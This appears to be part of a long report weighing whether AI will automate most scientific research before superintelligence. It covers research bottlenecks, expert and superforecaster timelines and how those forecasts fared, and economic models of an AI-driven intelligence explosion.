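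Nobody has measured this elasticity for science as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why thinking might replace experiments better than it seems to. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the most useful experiments, reanalyse old data in much more detail, and use simulations in fields such as materials science and biochemistry. The chemist with a million simulations is a small example of the last. These are good points, but each has limits. A simulation, for example, is only as reliable as the measurements behind it.

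*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century of progress even if medicine stood still. But a field that becomes much more productive can also become a smaller part of the economy. Agriculture made huge gains in productivity and now accounts for less than 1% of US GDP. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that average progress across fields doesn't translate directly into progress for the whole economy.

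In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if extra researchers quickly run out of useful work to do in parallel because they have to wait for experiments that can't overlap. Growth then depends on the logarithm of effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds up technology only about thirteenfold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under that assumption.

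Their best reply is that physical capital can grow too. AI could manage people who build robots, and the robots could then build laboratories, factories and more robots. Karnofsky similarly argues that fully automating a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels and mining robots, might be enough for explosive growth. But MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for a power station or a high-tech factory at one to three years. In one of their examples, the stock of automated factories grows by 75% every two years. If laboratories grew at that rate, the 6.5-fold increase would take almost seven years.

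A century of progress in a decade is possible, but it probably requires a huge expansion of laboratories and industry as well as abundant AI researchers. In the first few years after AI can do all the thinking, technology overall seems more likely to advance two or three times faster than ten times faster, though some fields would move much faster than that average.

### Three illustrations

The figures below illustrate how the bottleneck formula works in different kinds of field. They are not forecasts, and the inputs are guesses.

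| Field | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, counting proofs | AI does 98% of the work 100 times faster | About 34 times |
| Theoretical, counting results that people understand | AI does 70% of the work 50 times faster | About 3 times |
| Computational | AI does 75% of the work 10 times faster | About 3 times |
| Clinical, from first idea to approved drug | AI does a third of the work 4 times faster | About 1.3 times |

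The first figure may be too low for famous problems in mathematics. Researchers and AI systems resolved 32 of them in six months of 2026, more than 60 times the average rate for 1992–2025. Progress on less famous problems has been fast too. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. The table has 126 entries, and DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in 2026 by 7 October. However, older reporting is incomplete, and the count doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Understanding all these results takes much longer than producing them.

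In a computational field such as machine learning or climate modelling, AI can write the code and analyse the output, but large runs still take time on scarce computers, and people still have to decide which runs are worth paying for. A threefold gain assumes that these two steps take up only a quarter of the time. Many groups spend more than that on them, so they would gain less.

Suppose a drug takes four years of discovery and laboratory work, then eight years of trials and approval. If AI cuts the first part to one year, the total falls from twelve years to nine, because trials like rentosertib's would take as long as before. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many parts of faster drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability.

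AI could still help medicine a great deal by choosing better drugs to test. If one in ten drugs that enter trials currently reaches patients, and better choices raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would still take about nine years.

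## When do forecasters expect research to be automated?

Forecasts of when AI will automate research range from 2027 to the 2050s, mostly because they predict different events. Nobody has asked forecasters when AI will do the work that used to take more than half of the hours in STEM research. They have answered questions about easier achievements, such as AI solving one famous problem, or much harder ones, such as AI beating most professionals at every desk job.

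The main source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and AI policy, about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute surveys the panel in waves. *Wave 2* (2025) covered science, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covered AI R&D, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covered timelines. In 2025 the institute also ran a small pilot with METR on whether AI progress would triple in speed.

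The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to outdo human AI researchers in 2027. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of the US public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores many of these forecasts and quotes an older survey of AI researchers.

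| Who, and when | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median about 2054 |
| 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, 2025 | Before 2029, AI progresses as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024 | Medians of 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
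| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | About 30% in 2030, up from 3% in 2022 |
| LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2037 (public) |
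| LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | If it happens this century: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| US adults and Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults and 91% of staff expect it |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that people still supervise | Company target: March 2028 |
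| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than only on the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |

### Why the dates are so far apart

The panel's date of 2050 is for an AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI that did nearly all the desk work in science but was a mediocre negotiator would not qualify.

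The date also assumes that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers. Strictly, the experts were also predicting whether most of the panel would agree that such an AI exists, which could happen some time after it is built.

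The AI Futures Project's event could happen at one company, in one field, before anyone outside the company had used the system. OpenAI's event is even easier to achieve because people would supervise the researcher. OpenAI's date is also a target with no stated probability, so it isn't comparable to a median.

AI researchers have given much later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. The dates should be closer, because an occupation is a set of tasks, and AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people think about ability when asked about tasks, and about customers, regulators and employers when asked about occupations.

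A first demonstration can also come years before wide use. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is December 2035, from 17 forecasters. For a solution to count, the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the result. The Riemann proof of November 2026 would not meet the first condition, because a mathematician guided it.

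The effects of research can take even longer to appear. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. About 2.5 million people died of these diseases in 2023. The experts expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progressed slowly by 2030, and still expected 500,000 if it progressed rapidly and was very capable by then.

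The share of papers that engage with AI is a poor measure of automation, because it can include papers where people did almost all the work and miss projects where AI did most of it but isn't mentioned in the abstract. One panellist expected researchers to stop mentioning AI, as they have stopped mentioning computers.

The METR pilot was about a possible consequence of automation, faster AI progress. Forecasters estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years before 2024. Effective compute counts both more computing power and better algorithms. If a later model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

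They also answered assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Most of them apparently doubted that even very good AI researchers would triple the pace by then. The experts put the chance of a tripling above 50% only if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers. These medians are imprecise because there were only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

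### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

In the first wave of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cancer cures. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

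But the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Critics objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expected 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" would answer 30% however confident they were in that estimate.

Experts with different beliefs can expect the same share of the vote for the "rapid" scenario. An expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone on the panel will choose it, and a 77% chance that nobody will, expects an average vote of 23%. So does an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it. The institute accepted the point and changed its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

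The critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It included household robots that make coffee and AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so the slow option also covered worlds with less progress. Some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

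In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems and people still make nearly all the breakthroughs in 2030. That was already wrong for mathematics by October 2026. Household robots may still match the slow scenario, and panellists would then have to choose one scenario for a world that fits one in robotics and another in research. The question is therefore a weak guide to research automation, even with the corrected wording.

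### How the forecasts have done

Most forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were far too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 23% of its experts and 6% of the public expected the FrontierMath benchmark to be saturated by the end of 2030. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The experts' forecast for the Millennium Prize problems was also poor. They gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping, by 2027. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, a year after the survey closed, and the Riemann proof followed in November. Forecasts are usually scored by squaring the distance between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. The 10% forecast scores 0.9², or 0.81, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The experts gave odds above 50% only for dates in the late 2030s, more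 than ten years after the proofs.

*Wave 2* reports that the pessimists noted that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years, and doubted that language models could produce new concepts. Some also gave a procedural reason, that nobody can receive the prize until at least two years after publication. The optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a team was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The Navier–Stokes proof came from OpenAI, about two months after that period ended.

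Coding progress also outpaced the forecast. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) soon after the panel predicted that score for the end of 2030. A comment on the institute's post points out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, while the four leading models before it had solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than the five-year gap between forecast and result suggests. But Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, well above the forecast.

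In April 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel's experts predicted it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and its superforecasters predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd also expected slower progress, predicting 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. But superforecasters expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts do.

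Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Applying that rule crudely to OpenAI's target, which was 18 months away when the company announced its research intern, gives a range from March 2028 to March 2031. Some leaders were more over-optimistic than the rule implies. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

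Not every forecast was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They were fairly close on two other benchmarks and about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

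The misses are also correlated. Most of them happened because progress sped up after 2024 and forecasters expected it to slow down again, so five benchmarks rising together should count as closer to one surprise than to five.

### The 2027 forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times this year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", AI so good that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he made a judgement call that an 80% time horizon of one year, rather than three, would probably be enough.

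In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also began to use company revenue and reported speed-ups in coding. Kokotajlo, then the group's most bullish member, still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Three months later the whole team expected one in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In their most aggressive forecast in August, they had put the chance of that speedup at less than 4%.

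They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads gives late 2027, and staff estimates of their own speed-up give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is less reassuring because the methods rely heavily on about a year of data from one company. If that company's recent progress was a temporary jump, most of the dates would be later.

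The group seems to have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, though still among the more accurate forecasts. Their August model was too slow.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, and devotes a section to the many sceptics.

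### Inside and outside Anthropic

Sacher and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, so the gap between them on a Nobel-level discovery (39% versus 91%) mainly reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

Anthropic's staff and US workers differ just as widely about their own jobs. On average, employed US adults expect AI to be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their working hours by 2030, compared with 75% for Anthropic's staff, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). More than half of Anthropic's employees think AI will be capable of four-fifths or more of what they do now, while only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs.

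These answers come closest to the measure this report uses, because they are measured in hours. But they concern what AI will be able to do rather than what it will do, and a company full of programmers is a poor sample of the world's scientists. Anthropic's staff are worth listening to because they use the best tools every day, but they also chose to work there and stand to gain if they are right.

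Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults say it cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less. When the researchers put each group's answers into Anthropic's economic model, it gave median US GDP growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference. AI has affected GDP so little so far that 17.1% growth would require a far more abrupt change than any of the benchmark results show.

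### From benchmarks to whole fields

A common forecasting mistake is to assume that scores on any new measurable ability will rise by the same number of points each period, when they often grow by a constant factor at first. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 32% after two years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects two more points every six months will predict 10%. Todd admits to having made this kind of mistake. Forecasters who correct it should expect earlier dates for programming, data analysis and other work that computers can check.

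It is much weaker evidence of how soon people will use the new ability. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was again too low, but by a factor of 1.4 rather than by several years.

The panel's forecasts for medicine may hold up better for the same reason. Experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040, one of the few questions on which they were more optimistic than the experts. The nearer-term figures depend mostly on drugs that already exist. Even rentosertib, which is in its final trial, probably won't be approved before 2029.

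In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection to the AI Futures Project, arguing that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't show that AI will then master other fields, because those fields may need data that someone has to go out and collect. The objection doesn't rule out the 2027 dates, but it means METR's findings support the forecast for AI research much more strongly than the forecast for everything else.

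Forecasters' past misses justify much earlier dates for mathematics, theoretical computer science and AI research. In these fields, AI could plausibly take over most of the hours of work that people originally did before 2030. Computational work in other sciences might follow within a few years, depending on how quickly scientists adopt the tools. For experimental biology and clinical research, the dates should perhaps be a few years earlier, but people will probably still do most of the hours of work into the 2030s unless laboratory robots improve much faster than they have.

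## Would most science be automated before superintelligence?

If people still do most laboratory and clinical work into the 2030s, AI can take over most of science before superintelligence only if superintelligence is also some years away. Which happens first depends on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research, and on how quickly scientists in other fields hand over their work in the meantime.

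### Three possible sequences

Forethought sketches three possible paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly. An agentic superintelligence then arrives in a society much like today's, where most biologists still work in the lab. In a "turbocharged economy", AI takes on increasingly ambitious tasks in many industries. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people, society learns to handle many new technologies, and an intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later. On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it becomes much more powerful.

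Forethought published these paths in December 2025, and neither of the first two describes 2026 very well. AI publicly settled dozens of famous mathematical problems, which is hard to call a modest effect. But research didn't speed up across the board, since the biggest gains came in fields that need no laboratory.

### The case for science first

Forethought argues that AI could change a great deal before superintelligence. Others expect little change until extremely advanced agents appear, because they think progress will be too fast for anything else to develop and spread first. Forethought replies that today's systems already seem close to the kind that could transform parts of the economy. It also argues that technology rarely jumps, so the systems just before superintelligence should be able to bring about major changes themselves. And it says people can adopt a tool very quickly once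 it is good enough, even if they ignored it for years.

The reply about jumps seems the strongest, because superintelligence requires AI to beat the best people at nearly everything, including whatever AI is worst at. A system that misread dials or chose experiments badly would not be superintelligent, but it could still do the work that takes up most of the hours in many research jobs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

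Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* offers a less dramatic version of the argument. It predicted that AI would become about 95% reliable at many tasks it had previously completed only 1% to 5% of the time, but would not be intelligent enough to transform any one domain. AI's results in mathematics have already disproved the second prediction. Steady gains in reliability would be enough to automate most research, because researchers spend far more hours on ordinary work such as analysis, coding and writing than on having brilliant ideas.

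The reply about adoption is weaker. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them only about seven hours a week. Scientists can also adopt AI much more easily and quickly when they only have to open a program. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, describes a project in which GPT-5, connected to an autonomous laboratory, proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Most laboratories would have to buy and install a lot of equipment before they could do the same.

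### Would other jobs go before research?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, from 2025, disputes the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". Its economic argument rests on output elasticities. An output elasticity is the percentage by which the economy's output rises when one input rises by 1%. (It is a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution.)

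Epoch AI puts the output elasticity of labour in the US at about 0.6 and estimates that the figure for R&D is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. On these numbers, doubling all labour would raise output by 52%, and doubling R&D would raise it by 9%. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and the R&D figure is low because Epoch AI attributes only 0.4 percentage points of that growth to formal R&D. Investment in machines and buildings accounts for about half of the growth, and better management and learning on the job account for much of the rest. Even if R&D drove all the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling R&D would raise output by 23%.

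Epoch AI also argues that research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, it judges that six need only abstract reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important, which include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do all of these tasks, it should also be able to do many other, more routine jobs.

One good reply is that the elasticities compare equal percentage increases, but AI can expand desk research much faster than it can expand nursing or plumbing. If the elasticity of 0.12 still held for a thousandfold increase in R&D, output would be multiplied by about 2.3, a larger gain than from doubling all labour. Another is that the historical figures come from a world in which it takes over twenty years to raise and train a scientist, so nobody has seen what a sudden, very large increase in researchers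 would do.

Companies also don't always deploy AI where it would add most to GDP. Epoch AI notes that most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that pays for it, which gives companies a reason to automate other work instead. AI R&D is an exception, because a company that improves its own models keeps much of the benefit. Chan and colleagues add that AI R&D is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is where AI companies have the best data and the most expertise.

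Epoch AI expected ordinary jobs, such as those in retail and real estate, to be automated before mathematics and AI research. Events since 2025 also count partly against this order, because AI has taken over much of the work in those two research fields but has not yet taken over retail or real estate. The argument still looks sound for laboratory science.

Epoch AI's argument is about *full* automation of research, though, and AI could do more than half the hours of research work long before that. If AI takes over jobs incrementally, over several years or even decades, as Epoch AI predicts, it could still take over most research before superintelligence. It would also take over a lot of other work at around the same time.

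### The case for superintelligence first

AI could instead advance quickly by improving its own software (the algorithms, data and code that determine what it can do on a given set of chips). Suppose AI does all the software research. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers improve the software again. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

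Economists use a parameter called r to compare these two effects. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research, the total done so far, doubles once:

software level ∝ (cumulative research)^r.

To double the software, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the company also has twice as much AI labour to do it, because its software is twice as good. Each doubling therefore takes

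2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the recent pace. Full automation would probably shorten the first doubling, which would shorten every time in the table.

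| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until software improves ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | Never | – |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | About 14 months | 130-fold |

An r slightly above 1 is therefore much less explosive than one close to 2. Software improvement must eventually reach physical limits, and nobody knows whether a millionfold improvement is possible.

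### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued in 2025 that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which implies that r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are very wide, with bounds as low as 0.38 and as high as 3.2, and two of the three include values below 1.

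Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, while economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the pace and r stayed at about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

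The data behind r are also poor. The estimates use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort. They come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have come from bigger computers. But most of them leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

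In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model lets enough weak researchers replace a brilliant one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits progress into efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, because efficiency gains alone would leave AI waiting for people to do the tasks it can't, and capability gains alone would spread the same chips across more tasks.

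Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

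Even the explosions might accelerate slowly. If r were 1.07 in the simple model above, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last. Software would have to become more than a quadrillion times better before the pace of improvement rose tenfold, and it would probably reach some physical limit first.

But AI could become superintelligent without an explosion. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, points out that the computing power available to AI companies doubles about every seven months, while better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these trends double effective compute every 3.7 months, or multiply it by about 86 in two years. Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence needs. If a few more years of growth are enough, superintelligence could arrive before most laboratories have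 changed how they work, whatever the value of r.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Tadepalli's earlier analysis of Anthropic gave research labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing one of 0.45. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, which effectively multiplies r by 0.55. The central estimates of r would fall from 1.2 and 1.9 to 0.66 and 1.05, so progress would either fade or barely accelerate.

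That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that each can easily replace the other, with an elasticity of about 2.6. But models were growing too, so an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw computing, the elasticity is about zero, which means that extra labour adds almost nothing without extra experiments.

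One method therefore implies that there is no bottleneck, while the other implies an absolute one. The data can't settle which is right, since they consist of 27 yearly observations of four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training did. Josephson reports that the algorithmic advances that help large models most also take the most computing to find and validate, which gives some support to the pessimistic result. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this.

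Even if computing power limits software progress, the limit might take effect too late to matter. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, with an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Epoch AI argues that an explosion would end before software had improved tenfold if the elasticity were about 0.7, as it is between labour and capital in US manufacturing. The two positions assume similar elasticities, but the limit is very sensitive to the exact value. If labour and computing have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.83 allows a 32-fold speed-up and one of 0.7 allows only a fivefold one. But a fivefold speed-up would still fit five years of software progress into one, which might be enough to reach superintelligence before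 most laboratory work is automated.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. A large training run can take three months or more, and work that depends on its results has to wait. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the tools for dividing and coordinating work limit how many researchers can be useful at once. If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual calculation with r still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or progress settles at a higher but steady rate.

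Ord (2026) similarly argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equations can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each AI system takes to produce the next shrinks towards zero. A fixed cycle of three months would allow only eight generations in two years. That rules out infinite growth, but eight large improvements in a row might be plenty.

METR (2026) considered several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, computing and experiments, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. It also noted that AI's new abilities might turn out to be specific to R&D. In that case, AI might become superb at AI research without becoming superintelligent, which would leave more time to automate the other sciences first.

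Hardware could also drive an explosion. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for the loop in which AI designs better chips and 80% for the loop in which AI helps produce more chips. The hardware loops are slower because they depend on factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation with full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, which still produces runaway growth within six years. So explosive growth doesn't require AI to automate most science first, although scientists could hand over much more than 5% of their work in six years.

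### Would an explosion leave time for biology?

Ord points out that most of these models describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, in which AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but not smarter. A huge workforce of expert-level AIs could do a lot of science without being a superintelligence.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI model uses about half a million tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. A small fraction of that capacity could handle much of the reading, analysis and writing in biology.

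In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that most of an intelligence explosion might pass without much effort to automate sciences like biology, because companies would gain more by using their AI for AI research. This concerns him because methods for judging AI's work in biology might also help people judge its work on alignment, but may come too late if they are developed after most of the explosion.

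Carlsmith also suggests that AI might master biology only indirectly. Progress in AI research can often be measured with a number, such as a benchmark score. Biologists have to judge whether an experiment was interesting and what its results mean, which is harder to turn into a training signal. Developers might therefore keep training AI on tasks with clear scores until its general ability carried over to the rest of science. That could require much more powerful systems than automating biology directly would.

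Companies' behaviour so far is a reason for some optimism. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on mathematics and protein design while trying to automate their own research, and they can earn money from scientists. But during an intelligence explosion, a company would be more tempted than it is now to put AI research ahead of other science. Automated laboratories are also slow to build. If AI progress became ten times as fast within one to three years, there would be time for perhaps one or two rounds of construction. Carlsmith's worry therefore seems justified for experimental biology, but much less so for work that a scientist can give to a chatbot.

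### Has superintelligence already arrived?

Smith, who calls present systems superintelligent, argues that they reason, use language and recognise patterns at roughly a human level, and also have a computer's speed and memory. They can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and work without rest.

Smith doesn't think it matters that AI is still worse than people at some things. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent. Smith also suspects that AI may never get much better than the best people at taste, judgement and intuition, because humans may already be close to the limit.

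This is a reasonable description of present systems, but it makes the question of which comes first much less interesting. By the same logic, a pocket calculator was a small step towards superintelligence. Smith also thinks today's AI could take control of the planet only if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the process that produces AI. People who worry about a superintelligent agent usually have in mind a system with most of those things.

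| What counts as superintelligence | What comes first |
|---|---|
| Roughly human reasoning with a computer's speed and memory, as in Noahpinion | Superintelligence, which already exists |
| AI that outperforms the best individuals in almost every domain | Depends on the field |
| AI that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually all tasks | Probably most science, unless an explosion carries AI past both this bar and the previous one within a year or two |

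### The order, field by field

The verdicts below use the middle definition, and they count the hours of work that AI actually takes over.

| Field | More likely to come first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Automation | AI already solves many of the hardest problems, and programs can check the proofs |
| AI research | Automation | Companies want to automate it first, and an intelligence explosion depends on it |
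| Computational work in other sciences | Automation, by a small margin | It needs little new equipment, but scientists have to adopt the tools |
| Chemistry and materials | About even | Robots can do standard procedures, but most laboratories don't have them |
| Experimental biology | Superintelligence | People do nearly all the bench work |
| Clinical research | Superintelligence | Trials depend on patients, hospital staff and regulators |

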